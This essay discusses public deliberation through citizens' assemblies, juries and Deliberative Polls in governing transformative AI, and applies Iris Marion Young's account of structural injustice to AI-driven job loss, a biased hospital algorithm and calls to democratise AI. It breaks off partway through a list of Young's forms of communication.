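# Public deliberation and structural justice in the governance of transformative AI

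## What public deliberation over AI is and why people propose it

Public deliberation over artificial intelligence brings ordinary people together to learn about a question involving AI, discuss it and give a considered judgment. Participants need no expertise in the technology. The question may be as local as how a county office should use AI or as broad as how fast companies should develop the most powerful systems. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made an early case for governing AI this way in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, and governments and AI companies have since run such exercises.

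Much of the argument concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation that has used the term since 2016, later explained that most readers underestimate how large a change this implies. On the measures of human well-being and empowerment that the foundation charted, the industrial revolution brought a far larger change than the Black Death or the two world wars. Some writers set a lower threshold, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes several levels of change because some comparisons, such as the one with electricity, imply much less change than the industrial revolution brought. Whether AI will have effects as large as the industrial revolution's is contested, but the idea has spread well beyond its first advocates. In the Stanford Digital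 Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, warned that AI could transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, and much faster.

A small number of people make the main decisions about such systems. Company leaders decide what to build, how to train it and when to release it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, and industry produces over 90% of notable models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Investors decide which companies can afford to compete. The Next Web (2026) reported that they put $285.9 billion of private money into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister,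 argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that the governments of those two countries are also the best placed to shape the race. Governments have less control over any single release. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a proposed US framework under which a public evaluator would test each frontier model before release but could not block it. Some company leaders want more government control than that. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for mandatory testing in June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), and in September he and the heads of other labs called for a slower pace.

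### Deliberation, voting, polling and consultation

Deliberation is discussion in which people with access to the relevant information exchange reasons on roughly equal terms and stay open to changing their minds before they reach a judgment. Deliberative democrats, the political theorists who put deliberation at the centre of democracy, hold that a collective decision's legitimacy comes from the quality of the reasoning behind it. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, contrasts deliberation with merely aggregating preferences, as an election or a referendum does. People can vote in either without hearing the other side or giving anyone a reason.

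An opinion poll also aggregates views. It records what a representative sample thinks when the pollster calls, which on a subject like AI may be very little. Demand for AI regulation surged in the United States in 2026, but Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, points out that polls give only broad indicators of how the public would judge particular proposals. In a public consultation, an authority invites comments from anyone. Respondents select themselves and usually don't have to answer one another. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, lists consultation and representative deliberation as separate methods in its guidelines for public officials.

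The methods can be combined, and most deliberations end in some kind of vote or survey. But deliberation cannot include as many people as a referendum, because millions of people cannot all speak and listen in one discussion.

### Minipublics

The usual answer to that problem is the minipublic, a group of ordinary people who learn about an issue, discuss it and give a judgment. Members are picked largely by lot to reflect a population. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes such a group as a "mini" version of the jurisdiction, and its members can include residents who are not citizens. The idea is that the conclusions of a group resembling the population indicate what the population might think if everyone had the same time and information.

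Three formats come up most often in proposals about AI. The citizens' jury is the small one. Ned Crosby and the Jefferson Center developed it in the United States in 1971, and it produces a set of joint recommendations. The citizens' assembly is a larger minipublic, often of 40 to 200 people meeting over several weekends, that writes detailed recommendations; British Columbia held the first in 2004, on electoral reform. The Deliberative Poll, which James Fishkin developed in 1988, works differently. Its organisers survey the participants, let them question experts and talk in small moderated groups, and then survey them again. The product is a measurement of how opinions moved, with no jointly written text. In a chapter for the OECD, Česnulaitytė, in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, gives averages for processes that public authorities had commissioned up to 2020:

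| Format | Average size | Days of meetings | First to last meeting | Product | Processes counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 people | 18.8 | 47 weeks | Detailed recommendations | 6 |
| Citizens' jury or panel | 34 people | 4.1 | 5 weeks | Recommendations | 115 |
| Deliberative Poll or survey | 226 people | 1.6 | Consecutive days | Opinions before and after | 14 |

The assembly figures rest on only six cases, and a process's name is not a reliable guide to what took place. Česnulaitytė reclassified five self-described citizens' assemblies as juries or panels because they were designed like juries. Snohomish County in Washington State recently held what its organisers call a civic assembly on the county's own use of AI. It involved 40 residents over three weekends, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, which makes it closer in size and length to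 the OECD's average jury than to its average assembly.

### An assembly from start to finish

DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes citizens' assemblies, has published a manual for running them. It describes good practice as an advocate sees it, and most versions of the format follow much the same sequence of steps as the manual.

A deliberation starts with a convenor, usually a public authority but sometimes a company, which commissions it and receives its result. The convenor sets the remit, meaning the question the members must answer and the limits on their answer. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* advises convenors to put the question neutrally and in plain language, and to promise publicly, before the deliberation starts, to respond to or act on the recommendations. It also advises them to have a separate organisation, the operator, run the event, and an oversight group settle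 disputes. Securing the commitment and designing the process take at least two months. Budgets have ranged from $47,500 for a small local assembly in Brazil to several million euros for a national one in France.

Organizers then invite a random sample of households, often 10,000 to 30,000, and hold a second lottery among those who accept to pick a group that matches the population on traits such as age, gender and location. This can take another two months. Meanwhile, a content group of experts with differing views writes an information kit of 50 to 200 pages and draws up a list of speakers.

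The meetings open with a welcome from the most senior person available from the convenor, and the members agree on rules for working together. They question the speakers and can ask for more speakers if they think something is missing. Facilitators then lead them through small-group and plenary discussions, where they weigh options and begin drafting recommendations. DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* suggests showing the drafts to the convenor so that its staff can ask about unclear passages, while leaving the final wording to the members. The members vote on each recommendation. DemocracyNext wants 75–80% support before a recommendation enters the report. Česnulaitytė found that a simple majority was the most common rule, often with a minority report for the views that lost.

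After the members hand over their report, the decision-maker replies. DemocracyNext's *After the Assembly* calls for a formal public response that gives reasons for accepting or rejecting each recommendation, followed by a progress report three months later and another every six months after that.

People other than the members can influence the result at nearly every stage. The convenor has the most influence through the remit, because asking how to deploy a system safely presupposes that it will be deployed. Poorer, younger and rural people accept invitations less often, and quotas correct only for the traits that organisers count. The briefing is less independent than it looks, because in DemocracyNext's own model the convenor's representatives sit on the project team that appoints the content group. Facilitators can let confident speakers dominate or can draw out the quiet ones. A convenor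 that comments on drafts may improve them, or may talk the members out of a demand it dislikes. The voting rule can also change the result, since a proposal with 70% support passes under majority rule but fails under DemocracyNext's threshold. The convenor can then accept the recommendations that are easy to carry out and decline the difficult ones. Members can call their own speakers and control the wording, which gives them some protection, but not much against a narrow remit or a dismissive reply.

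### Reasons and doubts

The most common argument for using such processes on AI is about legitimacy. Decisions about AI will affect nearly everyone, and many of them depend on values. Claudia Chwalisz, in a speech summarised in DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, says that choices about facial recognition in schools and predictive policing, for example, are democratic questions rather than engineering ones. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, criticises the signatories of *We Must Act Now* for appealing to economists, policymakers and technology leaders and mentioning society only as a beneficiary. Elections are another source of legitimacy, but *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2025) argues that periodic elections no longer guarantee inclusive or responsive government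 on their own. It is also hard to infer voters' views on model testing from a general election.

Another argument is that diverse groups judge better. People with different lives notice different consequences, and some theorists, including Landemore, hold that a diverse group can outperform a smaller group of experts. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) observes that policy specialists currently write much AI safety policy in relative isolation. Wider participation might therefore improve it. But the paper also cites work suggesting that the benefits of diversity diminish as problems grow in scope and complexity, and AI policy is both broad and complex.

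The third argument is from justice. People with the least say over AI may bear a large share of its harms, and deliberation could give them a hearing that markets and lobbying do not. Many proposals therefore appeal to structural justice, the condition in which social structures do not systematically expose some groups to domination or deprivation. Critics answer that discussion can reproduce inequalities of status and information among its participants. Anthis and colleagues also distinguish a procedure that people perceive as fair from a fair outcome, and an argument from justice requires both.

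The standard objection to public deliberation is that ordinary people lack the expertise to diagnose why a model behaved dangerously. Some of the relevant information may also be too hazardous to share with them. In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) accepts both points and proposes that assemblies set out values and acceptable levels of risk beforehand, specialists handle the incident itself, and assemblies review afterwards whether institutions acted properly. This division is sensible but hard to maintain in practice, because how much risk is acceptable depends partly on how large the risk is, and experts disagree about that.

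Another objection is that assemblies are slow. Four months of preparation and 47 weeks of meetings add up to well over a year, long enough for a frontier lab to release several new models. Landemore concedes that in-person assemblies may be too slow and proposes a quick online consultation first, with slower deliberation to correct it later. The objection is weaker against a jury, which can finish its meetings in about five weeks. It also applies to legislation. In the essay that Axios reported, Amodei himself complained that policy "moves very slowly".

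The last doubt is that deliberation lacks power. A minipublic usually only advises the convenor, who makes the decision. Weinberg describes a recurring criticism of participatory processes, that institutions respond to citizens' recommendations opaquely or not at all. The worry is stronger when the convenor is an AI company. Chwalisz notes that the labs keep control of the agenda and are not bound by public input, and asks whether such exercises are oversight or "sophisticated forms of legitimacy-seeking".

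### Process quality, uptake and counterfactual impact

Whether deliberation lacks power is partly an empirical question, and answering it requires three separate measures. Process quality is how fairly and competently a deliberation ran, judged by whether its members were representative, the briefing was balanced, there was enough time, and the discussion was open to everyone present. Uptake is whether a decision-maker adopted a recommendation, whatever the reason. Counterfactual impact is whether a decision changed in a way it would not have without the deliberation.

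Suppose a city council plans to let software decide claims for housing benefit. It convenes fifty residents and gives them balanced briefings and four weekends to deliberate. They recommend that an official review every refusal, and the council adopts the rule. Process quality is high and uptake is complete, but the deliberation has no counterfactual impact on the decision, because the council's lawyers had said months earlier that the law required such a review and staff had already drafted the rule.

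In variations on this example, the measures diverge in other ways. If the council rejects the recommendation but delays the software by a year because of press coverage of the assembly, there is impact without uptake. If the software's vendor writes the whole briefing and the residents persuade a reluctant council to buy, uptake and impact are both high even though the process was bad.

Uptake is the easiest of the three to count, since it takes only a list of recommendations and a list of decisions. Counterfactual impact is much harder to establish, because nobody can observe what the same council would have done without its assembly. Evidence has to come from what the decision-maker said or drafted beforehand, or from similar places that held no assembly. A high rate of uptake can overstate an assembly's impact, because a convenor may prefer to ask the public questions when it already expects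 to like the answers.

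## What structural justice means and how AI bears on it

A fair deliberation can persuade the decision-maker and change the decision, but the decision may still be unjust. Many writers who want to judge AI by this standard of justice draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. Young wrote mostly about injustice and who should address it, so structural justice is defined mainly by contrast with structural injustice. She developed the idea in lectures and articles in the early 2000s. Her book on it, *Responsibility for Justice*, came out five years after her death (Godoy, *Reconceiving responsibility*).

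### Sandy and the housing market

Young's best-known example is a fictional tenant called Sandy. *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young, 2003) describes her as a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer buys her run-down apartment building in the city to turn it into condominiums, so she has to move. She already spends more than three hours a day commuting by bus and would like to live nearer her job. But most homes near the mall are single-family houses, and the few apartments cost too much. A letting agent goes out of his way to help her. She applies for a housing subsidy, but the wait is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom apartment a 45-minute drive from work and spends her savings on a down payment for a car. Then she learns that she must deposit three months' rent, which is typical there. She no longer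 has the money, so she and her children may become homeless.

Nobody in the story breaks a law or treats Sandy badly. Neither law nor custom requires the old landlord to find new homes for the tenants when selling, and a rule that did would itself change how the city allocates housing. The shortage comes from renters, buyers, lenders, developers, planners and regulators who each do what people in their position normally do. Affluent professionals who want to live downtown give investors a reason to pay for conversions, yet no one can trace Sandy's eviction to a particular buyer.

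Young also denies that Sandy is merely unlucky, like someone struck by lightning. A shortage of cheap housing is predictable in a prosperous city where nobody invests in non-profit housing on a large scale, and people could change the policies that lead to it. *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (Blog of the APA, 2025) argues that Sandy's position is also unjust because she lives in an affluent society where other people benefit from the practices that put her there.

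Young uses "social structure" to mean the positions people occupy in relation to one another, along with the rules, habits, resources and physical surroundings that determine what someone in each position can do. Sandy, a low-paid tenant, has fewer options than the owner of an apartment complex or the head of a zoning board, though they face constraints too. Structures exist only in what people do. Sandy wants to live in the suburbs partly because other people think suburbs are safer and more comfortable. When enough people act on that belief, shops and good schools follow them, the neighbourhoods they left decline, and the belief becomes truer. Past decisions also have lasting physical effects. The highway and rail routes that planners chose long ago still limit which jobs someone without a car can reach. Together, people's actions may produce an outcome that nobody intended and many participants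 regret.

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) says structural injustice exists when the combined actions of people in institutions put large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while enabling others to dominate or giving them abundant resources. She distinguishes this from one agent's wrongdoing and from a state's deliberate repression. Because the definition refers to a threat, people can suffer structural injustice before anything terrible happens to them, as Sandy did while she still had her old apartment. The definition also refers to large categories of people, so her story would be much weaker evidence of structural injustice if most tenants like her found homes easily.

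### Why fair shares are not enough

Much of modern political philosophy asks how a society should distribute goods such as income, rights and opportunities. Iris Marion Young thought this question important but incomplete. She wrote in 1990 that justice also concerns the institutional conditions people need to develop their abilities, communicate and cooperate (quoted in Critical Legal Thinking's *Iris Marion Young's Five Faces of Oppression*, 2023). She named two ways those conditions can fail, oppression and domination. *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination* (Naudts, 2024) explains that oppression stops people from learning and using skills, or from expressing their experience where others will listen, and that domination stops them from helping to set the rules they live under.

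A housing voucher would give Sandy a fairer share of her society's resources, and it might keep her off the street. It would not bring cheap apartments closer to the mall or give tenants a say in planning decisions, so the next person in her position would need a voucher too.

Young shares a starting point with John Rawls, the most influential theorist of distributive justice. Both hold that justice applies first to the basic structure of society, meaning the way its major institutions assign rights, duties and advantages, and McKeown's *Individuals as Agents of Justice* therefore treats both as structural thinkers. Young complained that Rawls said little about what a structure is. She disagreed more with luck egalitarians such as Ronald Dworkin, who hold that society should compensate people for disadvantages that are not their fault. On that view, Sandy and the victim of a lightning strike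 have the same kind of claim. Young distinguished their claims because society causes Sandy's difficulties, though she conceded in the 2003 lecture that she had no space to defend the distinction.

A distributive theory of justice can include power and opportunity among the goods to be distributed. Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, replies that talk of goods partly hides the relations and continuing actions that keep an injustice going. That seems right about bargaining power at least. A government can hand out vouchers, but a tenant's bargaining power depends on how many other apartments there are and how many other people want them.

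### Responsibility without blame

Young argued that people can be responsible for changing Sandy's situation even if nobody is to blame for it. She distinguished two models of responsibility. Under the liability model, people look for an agent who caused a harm knowingly and voluntarily, then punish that agent or demand compensation. Young considered this model indispensable for crimes. Under the social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to help change it, whether or not they have done anything wrong.

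Young's main illustration is the clothing trade. The American retailer J.C. Penney contracted with more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and garment workers' wages often came to less than 6% of the retail price. A factory manager who hires thugs to beat workers is guilty of a crime, but convicting him does nothing about the pressure for low prices, and Young observes that when one sweatshop closes, two more are likely to open elsewhere. Her social connection model therefore differs from liability. Under it, people question the conditions that everyone treats as normal, and finding one person guilty does not excuse the rest. The focus is mainly on what happens next. Because no shopper or factory can change the industry alone, people can meet this responsibility only by acting together. Young also had a tactical reason for avoiding blame, because people who feel accused tend to look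 for someone else to accuse.

Sharing a responsibility does not mean having an equal part in it. In her 2003 lecture Young suggested that people consider their connection to an injustice and their power, privilege and interest. In later versions collective ability took the place of connection, which had become the basis of the whole model. Gunnemyr (2020), in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, helpfully separates the question of who is responsible from the question of what each of them should do. Contributing to the process settles the first for Young, and the four considerations help with the second:

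- Power is the capacity to influence the process. Agents who cannot respond to every injustice should concentrate on those where they have the most influence.
- Privilege is benefit from the process. Affluent home buyers have little power over the housing market, but they can adapt to changes in it without serious hardship, so others can ask more of them.
- Interest is a stake in keeping or changing the process. Its victims have the greatest interest in change and often understand best how it works, so Young gives them a share of the responsibility and wants their voices to carry particular weight.
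- Collective ability is membership of a group that can already organise people, even if its members are neither powerful nor privileged. The Carnegie Council, which summarised a talk by Young, describes it as the capacity to help mobilise others. Unions, churches and student associations are typical examples.

### A claims handler loses her job

Suppose Denise, who is 52, handles claims for an insurance company in a small city. An AI laboratory trains a model that can do most of her work, using processors from a large chip maker. Rival insurers adopt the model and cut their prices. Denise's employer does the same, gives 60 staff, including Denise, the notice the law requires and pays them severance. She retrains as a bookkeeper, but local firms have begun to use similar software for their accounts. Her unemployment benefit runs out after six months because legislators designed it for people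 who move between similar jobs. She and several of her former colleagues try to sell their houses.

As with Sandy, everyone has kept to the rules. Young's four considerations would sort the participants roughly like this:

| | Power | Privilege | Interest | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | High: decides what to build, sell and release | High: earns money from each customer | Wider use of its models | Can agree on standards with a few rivals |
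| Chip maker | Moderate: decides whom to supply, with little say over layoffs | High: profits whichever laboratory succeeds | More demand for computing | Industry bodies |
| Government | High: controls taxes, benefits and employment law | Moderate: may collect more tax | Divided between growth and voters' jobs | High: can bind all firms at once |
| Insurer | Moderate: controls the timing of layoffs and help for staff | Moderate: saves money until rivals cut prices too | Lower costs | Trade association |
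| Denise | Low | Low | Strongest interest in change | Union or former colleagues |

The insurer resembles the sweatshop owners in Young's example, who say with some justification that competitors would undercut them if they paid more. It could still delay the layoffs or warn staff earlier. The government can remove this competitive pressure by imposing the same duties on every insurer, and it can redesign the benefit. The laboratory could study which occupations its next model is likely to affect and tell governments before releasing the model. The chip maker is less directly connected to Denise but profits from the whole process, so it could reasonably help pay for the transition. Denise can explain why the retraining failed, which the others may not know, and can organise with the other 59.

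The table also shows, as Young acknowledged, that the agents with the most power often have the most interest in leaving things alone. The considerations indicate what the laboratory ought to do but give it no new motive to do it, and Young expected that weaker groups would have to put pressure on stronger ones. The considerations also don't determine each agent's exact share. Two reasonable people could fill in the table the same way and still disagree about whether the chip maker should pay a tenth of Denise's lost income or nothing.

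### The hospital algorithm

Denise is invented, but researchers have documented a real case with a similar pattern. American hospitals use algorithms to find patients with complex medical needs and offer them extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied one of these algorithms in 2019. It used insurance records, including diagnoses, treatments and past costs but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost. The developers had assumed that cost was a good measure of medical need.

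The algorithm predicted costs well. Himmelreich and Lim point out in *AI and Structural Injustice* that Black and white patients with the same risk score had the same average medical costs. But the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Suppose hospitals spend $10,000 a year on a white patient and $7,000 on an equally sick Black patient. An algorithm that predicts both amounts perfectly will rank the white patient higher, and if the programme admits everyone above $8,000, it will admit only the white patient.

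In Obermeyer and colleagues' study, Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients whom the algorithm selected automatically, and would have made up 46.5% if selection had followed health. Himmelreich and Lim instead report the figures as shares of Black patients, saying that the programmes reached 17.7% of them when more than 46% should have received help.

Himmelreich and Lim explain the result by offering several hypotheses about why spending differs. Doctors and nurses may respond less to Black patients' needs because of stereotypes they have absorbed without noticing. In many parts of the United States, white patients live closer to medical facilities. Black Americans also trust the medical system less, which may lead them to use it less. People often attribute this distrust to the Tuskegee study, an infamous case of medical abuse, but too few Black Americans know of the study for it to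 be a sufficient explanation. Himmelreich and Lim do not estimate how much each factor contributes. They call the explanation structural because none of the factors requires a malicious programmer and most involve habits, places and expectations that nobody in particular controls.

The decision to predict cost, though, is one link in the chain that is easy to trace. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, describe a better choice by Pierson and colleagues, who trained a system to read X-rays of arthritic knees. They used patients' own reports of pain as the target because doctors' diagnoses might contain existing biases. Poorer patients and patients of colour report more knee pain than standard diagnoses can account for, and the new system explained much more of that difference. Developers can therefore repair a good deal on their own. But a better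 target in the hospital algorithm would not change the gap in spending, and the next developer who used cost as a measure of need would face the same problem.

### From fair algorithms to just institutions

Much technical research on AI bias looks for fairness metrics, which are mathematical tests of whether an algorithm treats groups equally. Kasirzadeh argues that most of these metrics test distribution. In the dispute over COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will commit further crimes, journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled "high risk". Defenders of the software answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both sides measured how the software distributed accuracy or error, and neither measurement shows why the groups'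 recorded rates of reoffending differ.

Kasirzadeh gives the example of Mandy, a tenant in a city where a fast-growing technology company's well-paid staff push up housing costs. Her landlord evicts her. Under public pressure, the company offers residents cheap loans and uses an algorithm to allocate them by a respectable fairness metric. Mandy gets the maximum amount but still cannot afford to live in the city and will probably fall into debt, while the company announces that it has put social justice into practice. Kasirzadeh argues that a fairness metric has moral weight only in light of what caused the problem, and that developers and their employers have all four kinds of reason on Young's list to look at the cause. She does not want developers to abandon fairness metrics.

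Lin and Chen define AI bias as what happens when AI systems interact with other social factors and make existing inequalities worse, and they argue that it can arise at every stage, starting with the choice of problem. Funders in the United States spend 3.4 times as much per patient on cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, as on sickle cell anaemia, which is similarly severe and mostly affects Black people. A developer looking for a well-funded problem is therefore likely to choose cystic fibrosis before collecting any data. Once a system is in use, a wealthy hospital may use it to assist its doctors while a poor one relies on it in place of doctors it cannot afford. Lin and Chen conclude that equal accuracy is not enough and that in some areas nobody should build the system. They want members of the public, especially marginalised groups, to help choose the problems and the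 standards of performance, and they mention minipublics as one way to do this.

Himmelreich and Lim compare this approach with two common alternatives. One is to weigh harms against benefits, which can miss effects that fall on a group without clearly harming any one member, such as those of a stereotype in advertising. The other is to publish a list of values, which may give little guidance when the values conflict. They favour a theory of justice because it addresses whether those who hold power can justify that power to the people subject to it. They leave open whether AI is a tool that operates within society's basic structure or has become part of that structure, as the tax system and the courts are. This question matters more as AI spreads. The philosopher Iason Gabriel has argued that AI is already part of the structure.

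### What the idea adds for transformative AI

Most of this literature is about systems that score or classify people. Applying it to transformative AI requires more forecasting, and the mix of evidence and forecasts is different for ownership, work and the position of poorer countries.

Control over AI is already concentrated in the handful of companies that build the most capable models. Himmelreich and Lim add that AI research is so expensive that powerful companies largely decide which problems it addresses, and that these companies also fund much of the academic work on AI ethics. A few owners are forecast to receive a large part of all income and to control services that everyone needs. A purely distributive response would be to tax the owners and pay everyone a generous dividend, but on Young's account that could still leave an injustice. The recipients would be well off but still dominated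 if a handful of firms could cut off essential services or get the dividend abolished through lobbying, and the recipients had no say in how the firms used that power.

Software can already replace some workers, so a case like Denise's could happen now. Economists disagree about forecasts of mass displacement, in which most of the jobs she could move to would disappear too. The structural account highlights a loss that income figures would miss. Workers have often gained influence by threatening to stop working. If employers no longer needed them, they would lose much of their collective power to bring about change just when they had the greatest interest in it, even if generous benefits replaced their wages.

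Workers in poorer countries already do some of the least pleasant work in AI. Naudts cites field research by Miceli and Posada on companies that outsource data labelling to low-income countries, where workers do repetitive tasks under surveillance and have little prospect of advancement. Some data workers filter violent or sexual material with little or no psychological support, while users elsewhere get the cleaner product. Lin and Chen note that many widely used open datasets come mainly from the United States and Europe, so systems trained on them may work less well elsewhere. Deep dependence, in which a country runs its schools, clinics and tax offices on foreign models that it can neither inspect nor replace, is still a forecast. A supplier could then do great damage without meaning to, by raising prices or withdrawing a service for ordinary commercial reasons.

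The forecasts for all three depend on how capable AI becomes and on what governments do. They can justify preparation, but they are not evidence that the injustice has already occurred.

### Objections

Himmelreich and Lim report that sceptics regard structural injustice as a set of loose and perhaps ideological conjectures that never specify a cause. They reply that social scientists use structural explanations all the time. The hospital case supports them, because researchers can test each hypothesis about spending by measuring distances to clinics, surveying trust and comparing spending on equally sick patients. The reply gives less support to the overall verdict of injustice. Not every difference between groups is unjust, as Himmelreich and Lim accept, and someone determined to blame a structure can always find one. A claim of structural injustice is more convincing when it names the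 mechanism and predicts what would change without it.

A more damaging criticism is that Young excuses powerful wrongdoers. Lin and Chen cite the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's criticism of Young's claim that political responsibility does not involve blame. The worry is that if responsibility concerns only the future, a company could neglect it every year and never be at fault. Maeve McKeown has since distinguished pure structural injustices, such as climate change, from avoidable ones, such as homelessness, and deliberate ones, such as sweatshops. The last two labels suggest that some agents could have prevented the harm or are choosing to continue it.

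Young insisted that those who break the law or abuse others remain liable, and Himmelreich and Lim say that some participants in a structural injustice may be blameworthy. Kasirzadeh goes a little further and allows blame for those who fail to take their forward-looking responsibilities seriously. With that addition, the theory can meet the criticism. Denise's insurer may be blameless, but a laboratory that knew its product would cause mass layoffs, hid the evidence and lobbied against unemployment benefits would be to blame, however many others had contributed.

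Gunnemyr argues that participation, the foundation of the model, is neither necessary nor sufficient for responsibility. A wealthy country with no AI industry might be well placed to help displaced workers abroad even though it contributed nothing to their situation. Denise may have used a chatbot once or twice, which seems a poor reason to hold her responsible for what happened to her. This objection is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know exactly who is responsible. It matters less to a group of citizens deciding what to ask of the government or a laboratory, since both institutions contribute to the process and can change it.

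Critics also complain that Young never describes a just structure. Himmelreich and Lim regard starting from injustice as a strength, and people can recognise that Sandy's position is wrong without agreeing on an ideal housing policy. Naudts finds more positive content in two aims from Young's earlier work, self-development and self-determination. Under these aims, people should have a real chance to develop and use their abilities and to take part in the decisions that govern their lives. The aims offer some guidance, but they do not settle hard trade-offs. If the AI model makes insurance cheaper for a million households and ends the careers of 60 people, Young's theory requires that the 60 get a hearing and that someone address their insecurity, but it provides no way to weigh their losses against the cheaper insurance.

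### Questions for a deliberative process

However, the theory is precise enough to generate questions about any public deliberation on AI. Two of the questions below are adapted from Lin and Chen's questions about AI development.

1. Which groups does the present arrangement expose to domination or deprivation, how does it do so, and who gains? An assembly on AI and jobs should hear evidence about the mechanism as well as the number of layoffs.
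2. Could the members challenge the conditions that everyone else was treating as normal? If an insurer asks a jury only how to introduce the software considerately, the jury cannot consider whether a six-month benefit still makes sense.
3. Who had a say in developing the system and in deliberating about it, and did the people in the weakest positions affect the result?
4. Would the recommendations reduce the existing imbalance of power, reproduce it or make it worse, and do they ask most of those with the most power to act? A report that tells Denise to retrain and asks nothing of the laboratory, the insurer or the government would do badly on this question, even if every member had voted for it.

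## Whether justice requires the public to deliberate about AI

If a housing market is unjust, justice does not necessarily require the tenants to hold an assembly. The city could build cheap apartments, or the tenants could organise a rent strike. So anyone who thinks structural injustice calls for public deliberation about AI has to explain why deliberation is the remedy. Writers on AI ethics have supplied most of the parts of such an argument, usually under the heading of "democratising AI".

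### Four meanings of democratising AI

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four things that people mean by the phrase:

- Democratising use means making AI tools available to more people, for example by lowering their price.
- Democratising development means helping more people build AI. Over 1,000 volunteers around the world developed BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages.
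- Democratising profits means sharing the money that AI earns. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, a company would promise to give away a meaningful part of its profits if they ever exceeded a threshold such as 1% of the world's economic output.
- Democratising governance means sharing influence over decisions about whether, how and by whom AI is used, developed and shared.

These aims can conflict. Software that discovers drugs can also discover toxins for chemical weapons, so a public with a say in governance might vote to restrict its use. Seger and colleagues give governance precedence because they think the other three aims are desirable only if the people affected want them. They prefer to call wider access "broad accessibility" rather than democracy.

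Lin, in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, accepts the broader label but asks how each version affects existing imbalances of power. Cheap tools can reduce these imbalances. For example, health workers in India, where eye doctors are scarce, use a system developed by Google to screen for diabetic eye disease. But wider use of the hospital algorithm would spread its injustice. The argument from structural justice is about governance, and in both cases the patients have no say in it.

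### From structural injustice to deliberation

Assembled from Young, Lin and others, the argument goes like this:

1. People who benefit from a social structure find it hard to see how the structure harms others.
2. The people it harms know things about the harm that others don't.
3. It is unjust to subject people to decisions that shape their lives and that they cannot contest.
4. Inclusive deliberation brings the missing knowledge into decisions and gives people a way to contest them.

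Therefore, justice requires inclusive deliberation about AI.

The claims about knowledge come from feminist standpoint theory, which holds that people's social position strongly influences what they know and that marginalised people have valuable resources for recognising injustice. Lin's example is a health app that Apple called comprehensive but that could not track menstrual cycles. A design team with more women would probably have caught the omission.

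The example supports a modest version of these claims. Apple's designers could understand the problem as soon as someone pointed it out. People who suffer a harm can also be unable to see its cause. A Black patient whom the hospital algorithm ranked too low could not have discovered this from her own experience, and researchers needed thousands of records to find the pattern. An interviewer could also collect everything the affected people know without giving them any part in the decision. The claims about knowledge are therefore a good reason to ask people about their lives, but not yet to deliberate with them.

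The third premise provides that reason, because being subject to such decisions is what Young called domination. In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) use the philosopher Philip Pettit's related idea that domination means being at the mercy of someone else's will. The subjects of a kind dictator are still dominated, because nothing guarantees that the kindness will last. Maas and Moreno Inglés think developers who consult the public only when they choose to have a milder form of the same power.

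Taken literally, the premise covers too much. A café that changes its opening hours affects customers who have no vote, and nobody thinks this unjust. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) apply Young's definition to AI in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* and acknowledge that it leaves open how much influence over someone's life counts. The premise is most convincing when the effects are serious and people cannot go elsewhere, as with people claiming unemployment benefit, who cannot switch to a welfare office with better software.

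Even then, people can contest a decision without deliberating about it, by appealing to a court or voting out the government. And a jury of 34 people gives the other claimants no way to contest a refusal, and it gives its own members none either if the agency can ignore them. The fourth premise is therefore the weakest, and "requires" is too strong for the conclusion. Justice plausibly requires that people can make themselves heard and can challenge decisions that seriously affect them. Deliberation is one way to provide this, if it is inclusive and has some influence.

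### External and internal exclusion

In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Young explained what "inclusive" should mean. External exclusion keeps people out of a discussion or decision. Internal exclusion happens when people are present but others ignore them, talk over them or don't take them seriously.

Suppose a county holds a hearing at two o'clock on a Tuesday about software that checks benefit claims. Most people with hourly jobs cannot come, which is external exclusion. One claimant does come and describes how the software stopped her payments for a month. The chair thanks her and the panel goes back to discussing error rates, which is internal exclusion. Quotas and evening meetings would help with external exclusion but not with internal exclusion.

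Many theorists of deliberation had taken calm, orderly argument from shared premises as their model. Young thought this model favoured people whose education had trained them to speak that way, and that shared premises were often what was missing. She wanted to add three other kinds of communication:

- Greeting is publicly acknowledging the people present, including opponents, as people to whom one owes an answer. It proves nothing about the issue, but people who have not received it have little reason to trust the discussion.
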